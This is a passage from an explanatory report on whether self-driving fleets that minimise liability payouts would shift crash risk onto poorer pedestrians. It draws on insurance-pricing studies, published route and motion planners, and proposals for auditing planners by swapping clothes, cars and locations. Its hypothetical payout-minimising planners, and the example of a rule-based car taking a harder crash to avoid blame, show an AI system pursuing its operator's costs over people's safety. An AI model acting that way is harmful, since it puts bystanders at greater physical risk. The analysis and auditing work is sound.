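Before the ban, drivers in the expensive ZIP code paid an average of $1,120 more than drivers in the cheap one. They now pay $480 more, about 43 percent of the original gap. The ban helps the average driver in the expensive ZIP code, but it costs ten drivers elsewhere $800 each because of their low scores. If insurers used a map of small squares, nearly all of the gap would return, since the squares identify the ZIP code almost perfectly.

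Michigan bars car insurers from using credit scores but allows insurance scores, which contain much of the same information. The Markup found that before the reform, none of the insurers it examined had used credit scores, only insurance scores, so the ban on credit scores did not remove anything they had been using.

A fleet that agreed to keep ZIP codes out of its payout model could use coordinates instead, as Allstate did. Its vans already need them for navigation. If the fleet gave up coordinates too, a refitted model would put more weight on the cars and clothes that the vans' cameras record.

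### California's limits on weights

California limits how much weight insurers may give a factor, which makes it harder to substitute proxies. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, the driver's record must count most, followed by annual mileage and then years of driving experience. Insurers may use territory only as an additional factor that counts for less than these three. Nothaft and Cooney recommend that Michigan adopt the same three mandatory factors, because insurers in Michigan replaced forbidden factors with proxies.

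The two-feature example shows why adding a cap might work better than a ban by itself. If the regulator bans the use of ZIP codes and also caps the extra charge for a low score at $200, the insurer breaks even by charging $1,700 for a low score and $1,500 for a good one. The average gap between the two ZIP codes falls to $120, compared with $480 under the ban alone.

But drivers with low scores in the expensive ZIP code still cost the insurer $2,200 each, so it loses $500 on each. It would have a reason to advertise elsewhere or make it inconvenient to buy a policy in that ZIP code. A regulator that caps weights therefore also has to watch where insurers sell. A fleet under a similar cap might serve some streets less, which would change its activity level even if its care level stayed the same.

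### The ZIP code debate in Illinois

In Illinois, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias campaigned against pricing by ZIP code, credit score and age over 65. His office commissioned a study from the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), according to NPR Illinois' *Car insurance premium inequities are driven by age, credit and ZIP code* (2026). An insurer typically multiplies a base price by a factor for each of the customer's characteristics. For its report, *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), ORCAA averaged the ZIP code factors that several insurers had filed with the state for two places, one near the top of the range and one near the bottom.

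| | Harvey (60426) | Warsaw (62379) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 65% | 1% | |
| Bodily injury factor | 1.59 | 0.62 | 2.57 |
| Property damage factor | 1.26 | 0.75 | 1.67 |

If two drivers differed only in address, the one in Harvey would pay more than two and a half times as much for bodily injury cover as the one in Warsaw. The comparison shows how much ZIP codes can change a price, but it is weak evidence about race. Harvey is a suburb of Chicago and Warsaw is a small town downstate, so they also differ in traffic, and two places are too few to establish a pattern across the state's roughly 1,400 ZIP codes. ORCAA also didn't compare the factors with claims.

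The bodily injury factor is more useful for a fleet than the property damage factor, because bodily injury cover pays the people a policyholder injures. If drivers from Harvey simply crashed more often, both ratios would be about the same. The bodily injury ratio is 54 percent higher, so their crashes probably lead to more or larger injury claims relative to the property damage, though insurers' profit margins could differ between the two kinds of cover. Some of the people they injure presumably live nearby. A fleet that learned from such costs might drive more carefully in Harvey or send fewer vehicles there, as it might if it learned from rideshare insurance costs in Chicago.

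Illinois Senate Bill 714 prohibits "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory" car insurance rates and lets the state review them, but doesn't forbid pricing by ZIP code or credit score, according to Shaw Local's *Insurance regulation bills clear Illinois General Assembly* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker has signed the bill, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Gov. Pritzker signs bill into law allowing motorists to challenge car insurance* (2026), and it takes effect in July 2027.

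In insurance, prices are "unfairly discriminatory" when they differ for people who pose the same risk. Using a ZIP code that accurately predicts claims would normally meet this standard. Abe Scarr of the consumer group Illinois PIRG told NPR Illinois that the state might use the phrase to reject rate increases that rely on credit ratings, but that he hadn't seen other states do so. A stricter bill in the Illinois General Assembly would require insurers to show that their pricing models do not disparately affect customers by race, sex or several other characteristics.

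### Whether place predicts losses

Insurers say their prices vary by place because their costs do. Auto Club told The Markup that crowded roads in cities lead to more crashes and that claims there cost more because of litigation. Other insurers mentioned uninsured drivers, fraud and the price of repairs. If regulators forbid pricing by place, drivers in low-cost areas have to pay part of other people's claims. In the example, removing the ZIP code makes the 40 drivers with good scores in the cheap area pay $200 a year more than they cost to insure. This seems unfair, and some of them might buy less insurance.

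Michigan's regulator and several insurers similarly criticized The Markup's investigation for comparing location rates without checking them against past claims. The reporters acknowledged that such a check was outside the scope of their analysis. Their figures therefore show who lives in areas with high rates, but not whether insurers charge too much there.

They did test two of the explanations. If population density were the main cause, the racial gap should mostly disappear among equally crowded places. But in Auto Club's densest territories, The Markup found that over 70 percent of Black residents lived in the most expensive areas, compared with around 25 percent of White residents. Removing the types of cover that pay for theft and break-ins also made little difference at most of the insurers. These results weaken the case that density or car crime explains the gap, but they don't exclude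 lawsuits, fraud or uninsured drivers. (Before the reform, an estimated 60 percent of Detroit drivers had no insurance.)

A 2017 ProPublica investigation addressed the insurers' argument more directly by comparing premiums with payouts in California, Illinois, Texas and Missouri. According to The Markup's summary, drivers in less White areas tended to pay considerably more even after accounting for insurers' losses. An official report from Washington, D.C., gives the insurers some support. Between 2019 and 2021, Black policyholders there paid more than White ones but also cost insurers more in payouts. Washington doesn't permit pricing by territory, so factors other than territory must have produced the difference in premiums.

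"Low-risk driver" can also be a misleading term. A careful driver in Detroit who has never made a claim pays for crashes that her neighbors cause, and she can't reduce that charge by driving better. Insurers would answer that they need averages because they can't observe how carefully each customer drives, but devices that record braking and speeding have made that answer less convincing. Yet The Markup found that Allstate's tracking program could raise a very bad driver's rate by at most 40 percent, about the same as the average increase for moving from a mostly White area to a mostly Black one.

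### Unequal effects under the law

In US law, a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group has a disparate impact. Some statutes make this unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop enforcing such rules as far as possible. *Disparate Impact, Divergent Paths* (Naccarato, 2026) describes the effect on employment law. In a plan released in June 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said it would no longer start or pursue lawsuits based on disparate impact.

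An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own disparate impact cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Some states also have their own protections. California has long recognised such claims, New York and New Jersey have acted to preserve them, and the Illinois legislature sent its governor a similar bill in June 2026.

These employment rules would not help a pedestrian hit by a delivery van. Federal law has also recognised disparate impact in housing, but the pedestrian is usually neither the delivery company's employee nor its tenant. Insurance rules on unfair discrimination protect policyholders, not the people they injure. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which Judge Weinstein applied to damages, binds governments and courts but generally not private companies, and it usually requires proof of intentional discrimination.

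An injured pedestrian can still sue for negligence, but she has to show that the van's driving was careless. If a fleet drives with reasonable care in South and with extra care in North, she may have no claim, even if the company chose the difference to save money.

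## What existing route and motion planners minimise

Negligence law may not stop a fleet from taking extra care only where injuries are expensive, so the fleet's behaviour depends largely on what its engineers program the software to minimise. The published designs closest to a payout-minimising planner mostly minimise crashes or physical harm. But one of them, from Uber, lists insurance claims as another possible measure of risk, and a company could switch to that measure without redesigning much.

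### A route model trained on crashes

*Route Selection Using Machine-Learned Safety Model* (Srinivasan, Kyle and colleagues, 2022), a patent application by Uber, describes software that learns which routes lead to crashes. Uber records each trip and the route it gave the driver. The method labels each past route "accident" or "no accident", using claims or reports that drivers and passengers submitted, and fits a model that predicts the label.

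Most of the inputs describe the route itself: the number and length of its stretches of road, typical speeds, how sharply the driver has to turn, how many warnings the navigation gives, and whether the roads are highways, arterials, local streets or alleyways. The application also lists the time of day, day of the week, weather and traffic. It doesn't mention coordinates, ZIP codes or anything about the people on the street, but its list is open-ended.

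The hour and road class would be weak proxies for a victim's income. They might separate office workers at a weekday rush hour from people on a residential street on Sunday morning, but not one residential street from another. Another version of the software scores each road segment separately. It locates crashes by finding where a driver's phone stopped moving for an unusually long time. Each segment has an identifier, and if engineers used the identifiers as inputs, the model could learn a separate average for each street.

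The software can pick the candidate route with the lowest risk, combine risk with travel time and distance, or discard every route above a risk threshold. One patent claim covers sending the chosen route to an autonomous vehicle.

To make the model predict each trip's expected liability instead of its chance of a crash, engineers would only have to replace the accident label with the cost of the trip's claims, or zero if there were none.

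Suppose Hill Road has 2 crashes per 100,000 trips, at an average cost of $40,000 each, and Mill Road has 2.5, at an average of $24,000. A route planner using a model trained on crashes would send cars along Hill Road. A model trained on costs would predict 80 cents a trip for Hill Road and 60 cents for Mill Road, so a planner using it would choose Mill Road, even though Mill Road's crash rate is 25 percent higher.

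Minimising the expected cost of crashes might be a good choice, since a label that only records whether a crash happened treats a scraped bumper and a death alike. If crashes on a road cost less because traffic there is slow, a planner that minimises cost will prefer a safer road, but if they cost less because people there earn less, it will shift risk onto those people. Total costs can't distinguish the two cases, but a label based on the severity of injuries could.

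Srinivasan and colleagues mention this kind of change themselves. Their risk score may include the frequency and severity of insurance claims, alone or weighted together with crash probability, complaints about dangerous driving and other measures. They don't specify whether severity means dollars or injuries, though insurers normally mean dollars. They also suggest comparing two routing algorithms by the insurance costs of their routes, which carries the same risk as choosing between software versions by their premiums.

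Nothing in the application shows that Uber has ever used the model to choose a route.

### Two planners that share out risk

Motion planners use much more detail about the people nearby. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner from the Technical University of Munich that estimates the risk each possible path poses to every road user. It calculates risk as the probability of a collision times the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

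The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B,

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{u}{1+m_A/m_B}$$

where *m* is mass and *u* is how fast the two are moving relative to each other, which depends on their speeds and the angle of impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 kilometres an hour and the car's by less than 2. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts the change in speed and the point of impact into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

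The harm estimate leaves out property damage, age, gender and quality of life. A surgeon and a shop assistant of the same weight would therefore get the same value. The formula also predicts more harm to people in light cars than in heavy ones, so it could favour someone in a small hatchback over someone in a large SUV. Minimising repair bills would tend to favour the SUV instead.

The planner combines the risks in one cost:

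$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk to everyone nearby. *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and *J*<sub>M</sub> grows with the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. *J*<sub>R</sub> reduces the weight on people responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The weights *w* are adjustable. The planner also penalises discomfort and slow progress, but ignores both if every available path exceeds a maximum acceptable risk or is otherwise invalid.

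In a hypothetical case, engineers program a car to minimise payouts instead of harm. The car can pass two people on the left or on the right. One person's death would cost the company $3.0 million and the other's $1.8 million.

| Path | Risk of death, $3.0m person | Risk of death, $1.8m person | Total risk | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 in a billion | 5 in a billion | 10 in a billion | 2.40 cents |
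| Right | 2 in a billion | 9 in a billion | 11 in a billion | 2.22 cents |

The Munich planner would go left, where both the average risk and the difference in risk are lower, whereas a planner that only minimised payouts would go right. Even the equality term could become unfair if it compared expected payouts instead of risks, because these two people would appear equally treated when the one with lower likely damages faced 67 percent more risk.

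In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with one that considered only the risk to its own car. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the new planner, and the risk to the car itself was similar. But crashes did about as much harm to other road users with both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

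A term that gives less weight to someone who steps into the road illegally may discourage people from taking advantage of cautious cars. But people may cross illegally more often on streets where the city has built few crossings. If those streets are mainly in poor areas, the term could shift risk toward people there without using any information about income.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A cyclist may not see the car coming, or may suffer far more in the same collision. Their planner therefore calculates two risks, one for the car and one for everyone else, and can minimise either one or their average. It also penalises departures from the intended path and speed, and includes terms for staying on the road and for comfort. Severity depends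 on the collision's energy and which parts of the vehicles touch.

Across 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average risk instead of the car's own reduced the risk for each other road user by 8 to 22 percent and raised the car's by 7 to 9 percent. Minimising only the risk to others worked worst overall. In these simulations too, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict its movements.

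A robotaxi company usually has to compensate passengers as well as people outside the car, so a planner that minimises payouts might resemble the version that averages both risks. But it would also multiply each person's risk by a predicted claim, which would be easy to add to the severity estimate.

### Ranking blame among other rules

Liability already appears in at least one published driving design. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, specified its cars' behavior. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each scoring how badly a possible outcome breaks it. When the rules have a strict order, the planner compares outcomes on the most important rule and uses lower ones only to break ties.

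Human safety comes first, and one suggested rule minimises the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Another example gives avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault priority over avoiding those that someone else causes. Censi and colleagues tested this with a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane. The planner could not avoid a collision. When it treated all collisions alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When it gave priority to avoiding at-fault collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first case.

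The car took a harder crash to avoid blame. This is a step toward minimising expected liability, because blame affects one term in the formula, the chance of a successful claim. The rule leaves out the average payout, so the car would act the same whether a wrong-way driver was rich or poor.

A strict ranking would also limit the harm from adding a payout rule near the bottom. The rule could only choose between paths that tied on every rule above it, and exact ties are rare when the planner measures safety on a continuous scale. Ties would become common if engineers rounded the safety scores or counted every risk below some threshold as zero. But in a weighted sum like the Munich planner's, a large enough saving in payouts could outweigh some extra harm.

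Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy's code had about 15 rules and that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They argued that regulators, not engineers, should settle the priorities involving safety and liability after public debate.

| Design | What it minimises | What it can read about a possible victim |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Crashes, with claim severity as an option | Nothing individual, only the road, hour, weekday, weather and traffic |
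| Geisslinger and colleagues | Average, unequal and worst-case physical risk, plus delay and discomfort | Position, speed, mass, direction, point of impact, protection by a vehicle, rule-breaking |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | Expected collision severity, plus departures from the planned path and speed | Position, heading, speed, shape |
| Censi and colleagues | Violations of ranked rules | Whatever the rules require, such as energy transferred and who is at fault |

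A vehicle's shape or mass could suggest its price, but in these designs that information would not help the planner minimise its objective unless an operator also added claim costs to it.

### The cheaper car and the helmeted rider

Researchers recognised the problem with dollar costs well before these planners existed. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) considered a car that can't avoid a crash and chooses the path with the least expected damage. The most obvious measure of damage is its cost in dollars, as estimated by insurers. Goodall wrote that a car using this measure would hit the less expensive of two vehicles. If injury was likely, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, or a helmeted motorcyclist instead of one without a helmet.

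The well-known helmet example is a different problem from that of the cheaper car. A planner that minimised injuries would also steer towards the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. Uniform valuation would therefore not help the rider, although it would remove the part of a payout that depends on earnings. Hitting the helmeted rider is unfair because it puts more of the risk on people who bought protection.

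The legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney also examined the helmet problem in a 2016 article, *Crashing into the Unknown*, which asked how tort and criminal law would treat crash choices made in advance. A car that minimises liability can choose a different collision from one that minimises damage. Suppose the helmeted rider's injuries would cost $200,000 and the unhelmeted rider's $500,000. A car that minimised damage would hit the helmeted rider. But if local law barred riders without helmets from recovering anything, the company would pay $200,000 for hitting the helmeted rider and nothing for hitting the other. A car that minimised liability would then hit the unhelmeted rider and cause the worse injury.

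Age and sex can have the same effect. Goodall cites the safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a comparable crash, and a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age. A planner that recognised faces and minimised payouts would still take less care around the older driver if his death claim was less than a third of the younger one's, and less around the woman if hers was less than 78 percent of the man's. In Dominioni's wage figures, a white girl's lost earnings are 60 percent of a white boy's, so a woman's claim could fall below that threshold where courts use separate tables for men and women, though death claims cover more than earnings.

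Goodall recommends agreed, public rules that treat death as worse than injury and injury as worse than property damage. For cases those rules don't settle, he wants a safety measure independent of insurance industry standards, and suggests starting from the valuations doctors use to allocate donated organs. That seems a poor choice for traffic, because some of those valuations favour patients who would live longer, which could make age a factor again.

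### The same preference in every vehicle

A human driver who gives a little more room to a well-dressed pedestrian affects few people. In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu (2018) argues that the same small preference becomes systematic when thousands of cars share it. A manufacturer may install identical code in a whole fleet. Even cars that learn independently may converge on the same behaviour if they have similar goals and surroundings.

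Suppose each of 10,000 cars has 200 occasions a day to pass slightly closer to one of two people, and always chooses the one with the lower predicted payout. If each choice shifts a 1 in 100 million chance of injury onto that person, the fleet shifts about seven injuries a year onto people with lower predicted payouts. A single car would take over a thousand years to shift one injury, so nobody could detect the pattern from its record. Each choice would also be easy to defend on its own, which Liu thinks would make the pattern hard to challenge as discrimination.

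The argument is conceptual and has no supporting data. It is strongest if human drivers' preferences differ and partly cancel out, and the crosswalk experiment in Portland suggests that they may not. If most drivers already yield less readily to Black pedestrians, systematic bias is not unique to shared software. A bias written into shared code may also be easier to correct than the biases of a city's drivers, as Liu partly acknowledges, because a manufacturer can update every car overnight.

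Liu extends the idea by imagining an "immunity device", a transmitter that signals autonomous cars not to hit its owner. Society might first give the device to a few people whose work is especially valued. Others would then want one, and manufacturers would have to rank the owners. Expected payouts would create a similar ranking without any device and without anyone having to propose it openly.

### Why payout differences may hardly matter

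There is a strong case that a company would never find it worthwhile to act on differences in victims' likely payouts. Fault rules remove many of these differences. If a robotaxi keeps to the speed limit and a pedestrian runs into its path, the company may owe nothing, whatever the pedestrian earns. Driving carefully everywhere is also a simpler way to avoid claims than predicting who will bring large ones.

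For serious crashes, the payout may also be a small part of the cost. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Competition and the expense of expanding also contributed to that decision, but any plausible difference between two pedestrians' lost wages would have been negligible compared with losses of that size.

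If every death cost a company $100 million in lost business and regulatory trouble, the fleet in the speed model would impose only about 0.6 percent more fatal risk per kilometre in South than in North, compared with 27 percent when payouts were the only cost. Even a large fleet has too few injury claims to estimate such small differences reliably. A company caught doing this would also lose far more from the scandal than it had saved.

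These arguments are convincing for deaths caused by a famous robotaxi brand. They are weaker for minor injuries, which rarely make the news or lead to the loss of a permit, and for delivery and trucking fleets, whose crashes get less attention. They also depend on publicity being the same for every victim. If newspapers cover a surgeon's death more than a homeless man's, the difference in bad publicity adds to the difference in payouts. Route choice remains a problem too, because a tiny difference in cost can determine which of two equally long roads a planner chooses.

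Fear of scandal also depends on somebody noticing, which is harder with a model fitted to claim costs because the groups aren't explicitly listed in it, as they were in the school bus manager's plan. Goodall raised a similar concern that manufacturers might protect their own passengers too much, and that a neural network could hide this bias until someone studied long-term crash trends.

### What robotaxi companies measure

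Robotaxi companies publish safety results more readily than the penalties they use in training. Waymo's public figures mostly compare its crash rate, particularly for crashes with injuries, with that of human drivers. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, its researchers reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Tesla reports the miles its cars drive between collisions. These performance measures count a low earner's injury the same as a high earner's, but they may differ from what the software minimises.

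Waymo has also used insurance claims, in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re released in December 2024. The study compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. It found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The bodily injury result is based on only two claims against Waymo, both still open at the time.

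The comparison counted claims, so the size of a victim's lost earnings did not affect it. It could still miss injuries to people who don't claim, so a company that used claim counts to decide where its software needed improvement might neglect districts where fewer injured people claim. Counting crashes as well, as Waymo does, gives the company a way to notice those districts.

Counting claims rather than injuries is already a step toward measuring liability, and multiplying that count by average claim size, as insurers routinely do, would be another. None of this suggests that Waymo weighs pedestrians by their expected damages.

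### Germany's rule on personal features

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving similarly bans weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

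The rule would stop a car from recognising an older pedestrian and choosing to hit him because his claim would be small, but it would also stop the car from giving him extra protection for being frail. Evans's figures suggest that losing this protection would do harm, since a planner that ignores age can't take extra care around those most likely to die.

A payout-minimising fleet could probably comply with the rule against distinguishing people by personal features and still move risk toward people whose claims would be small. The street and the price of a nearby car are not obviously personal features. Clothing is harder to classify, and a court might well decide that inferring income from a coat counts as distinguishing by a personal feature. But if the planner predicts a payout from the whole scene without ever estimating income, it would be difficult to prove which feature it used.

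The rule also applies only when the car can't avoid an accident. The fleet in the two-neighborhood example speeds up in South on thousands of trips, almost none of which involve an emergency. By the time a crash becomes unavoidable, the car's speed and route have already determined much of the risk.

### One value for every life

Uniform valuation changes the planner's training target rather than its inputs. The planner would give the same injury the same weight no matter who suffered it, even if the company later paid the victims different amounts.

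Governments already do something similar when they decide whether a safer junction is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the US Department of Transportation's value for 2024. The department uses the same value nationwide, regardless of age or income, and values injuries as fractions of that amount. An injury it classes as serious counts for 10.5 percent, or about $1.4 million.

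A fleet could use these figures in place of payouts. A death would then cost $13.7 million in both North and South, and neighborhood, vehicle and clothing would no longer help predict the cost of a given injury. The fleet would also drive more slowly in both places, because $13.7 million is several times either predicted payout.

The official value has to replace the payout, because if the fleet added the two together, vans would still impose about 4 percent more fatal risk per kilometre in South. The company would also have to use the official value when choosing between versions of its software.

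The company would still pay more for some deaths than others, so it would still have a financial reason to abandon the policy. A regulator could require equal values in training and testing, or it could charge the company a fixed amount for each death, minus the victim's damages. The company would then save nothing by shifting a death from one person to another, as long as no victim's damages exceeded the fixed amount.

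A single national value is also open to objections. It counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9, which many people would reject when deciding how to spend a health budget. Governments use different values, so a company that applied each country's own would still take less care in countries where the value was lower.

Equal values would not produce equal risk either. Suppose South has poor lighting and few crossings, so a van is twice as likely to kill someone there at the same speed. With equal values, the fleet in the speed model would slow by about 13 percent in South, but people there would still face 15 percent more risk per kilometre than people in North. The city could reduce the remaining gap, which comes from the road, by installing lights and crossings.

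Sensors can cause a different problem. If the planner's cameras detect some pedestrians later than others, for example because of their height, clothing or skin colour, it will underestimate their chance of being hit. Multiplying that estimate by $13.7 million would not correct it, so the planner could assign every life the same value and still drive too fast toward the people it detects late.

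## Testing a planner by swapping cars, clothes and locations

An onlooker could not tell whether a planner that drives too fast toward a pedestrian detected him late or learned that people like him bring small claims. An auditor can investigate by running the same scene twice in a simulator and changing one feature that helps predict payouts, such as the pedestrian's coat, the make of the other car or the street's position on the map. If the planner drives faster, passes closer or brakes later in one version, the swapped feature caused the difference, but finding out why takes further checks.

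### Running the same scene twice

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a test of this kind built in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It has 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, and differ in only one targeted way. In one scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the test car's right of way. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary car, two of the tested driving models collided noticeably more often. Both had apparently learned that only emergency vehicles ignore right of way.

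A payout test could use a simpler scene, such as the one in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026), where a car approaches a crossing pedestrian on a straight road at 30 kilometres an hour. The outcomes include collisions, abrupt braking and the time between the car or the pedestrian leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. An auditor would let the planner set the car's speed, and would also record that speed at a fixed distance from the pedestrian and how closely the car passed.

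Software testers already write rules for how a self-driving car's behaviour should change between two runs. The rules in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) concern physical facts. For example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside or if it starts to rain. An equivalent rule for payouts would be that the car should behave the same when only the price of a pedestrian's coat changes.

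Simulated clothes may look too artificial for a planner trained on real video. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by rendering lifelike pedestrians into scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. When the pedestrians moved dangerously, the average score of seven driving models fell from 88.8 to 47.4, so the models did respond to them, though poorly. The same technique could probably render one pedestrian in several outfits with identical movements.

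Some recent planners also generate a written reason before choosing a path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed objects from the camera images of four such planners and found only a weak link between the stated reason and the path. An auditor should therefore compare how the planner drives, regardless of what its stated reason says about the coat.

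### Swaps that leave the danger unchanged

Even when the simulated physics stay fixed, a swap can change a planner's behaviour for reasons unrelated to damages, because the planner has learned what each appearance usually predicts. The two models in *Fail2Drive* misjudged an ordinary car because of how ordinary cars had behaved in training. A planner might likewise take more care around an old car because it protects its occupants less, which could hide a tendency to take less care because their likely damages are lower. The auditor needs swaps that indicate earnings but reveal as little as possible about likely injuries or behaviour.

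For cars, the auditor could keep the model year, size, weight and crash rating the same and change only the badge, or compare a luxury car with a cheaper one built on the same frame. Even then, a planner trained on payouts might give the luxury car more room only because it costs more to repair.

To test clothes, the auditor could swap a charcoal suit for charcoal overalls with the same outline and brightness. A reflective vest would be a poor substitute because it changes how visible the person is. The auditor also should not swap a young pedestrian for an older, frailer one.

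To test location, the auditor could keep the camera image the same and change the coordinates that the planner receives. The planner may have data showing that crashes on one street tend to be worse, so the test needs one pair of streets with similar injury records but different average payouts, and a second pair with similar payouts per injury but different injury records. A planner that minimises injuries should respond only to the second pair, while one that minimises payouts should respond to both. Coordinates that don't match the camera image might also affect the planner's behaviour, so the auditor should include a third pair with similar injury records and similar payouts, and check whether the planner responds to that too.

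An auditor who swaps a pedestrian's clothing in a picture could run a separate detector on the result and discard any swap that made the person easier or harder to detect. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, which tested six released planners on edited versions of real camera frames. They erased a pedestrian from each frame, or darkened the frame to look like night. The detector found the pedestrian in every original, in 8.5 percent of the frames after erasure and in 89.9 percent after darkening.

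The results also show how easily lighting could spoil a test. Yang and colleagues measured how far an edit moved the plan by averaging the distance between the old path *X* and the new path *Y* over 2.5 seconds:

$$\bar{D}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \lVert X_t - Y_t\rVert$$

Erasing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the picture did. The researchers treat darkness as irrelevant, which is debatable, since a careful driver might slow down at night, but three of the six planners sped up when the picture was darker. If brightness affects a planner's output more than a person's presence does, a slightly darker coat could change the plan in a way that looks like a response to income.

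The same planners would be poor subjects for a test of whether a victim's likely damages affect driving. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where he would have been. When he was put back in the frame, the planner genuinely avoided him in 15 of those cases. These were single plans made from recorded frames, so the cars had no chance to correct themselves a moment later. Still, a planner that barely reacts to a pedestrian will also barely react to a change in his clothes, and an auditor could mistake that for fairness. The auditor should first check that the planner slows for pedestrians at all.

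### Pedestrians whom software misses

Detection software misses some people more often than others, so a car can drive differently around different people even without payout data. The largest measured gap is by age. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that they missed 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse results for children. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gap arises because children take up less of the image.

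Sex made almost no difference by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men. For skin tone, the average gap was 0.44 percentage points and not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) describes earlier research that found more precise detection of lighter-skinned pedestrians. The direction of the gap therefore seems to depend on the detector and the images. Li and colleagues had only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all from one American data set. Robotaxis also often use lidar (laser ranging) in addition to cameras.

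Moura also describes a test in which a model failed to recognise a woman who moves her wheelchair backward with her feet, and indicated that the car should drive on. This is only one anecdote, but people who move in unusual ways are rare in training data.

Clothing can matter more than any of these. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, ran a test on a track at night. Three 2023 cars with automatic emergency braking drove at 25 miles an hour toward a dummy crossing their path, and the researchers changed the dummy's clothes and the lighting. The table, from *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025), shows how much each car slowed on average when the crossing was weakly lit (10 lux).

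| Car | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The strips resemble those on roadworkers' clothing. Someone comparing a white suit with a roadworker's outfit might see the Honda brake hard for one and not at all for the other, and wrongly conclude that the car had learned about wages. The motoring organisation AAA got similarly mixed results from four cars, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. At night, high-visibility clothing sometimes helped the systems avoid the dummy and sometimes kept them from detecting it at all.

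### A test with wealthy and poor pedestrians

One recent test did vary wealth. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to describe street images in words, checked the results by hand, and kept 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then added personal details, such as "wealthy" or "not well off financially", and had four language models decide whether the car should stop.

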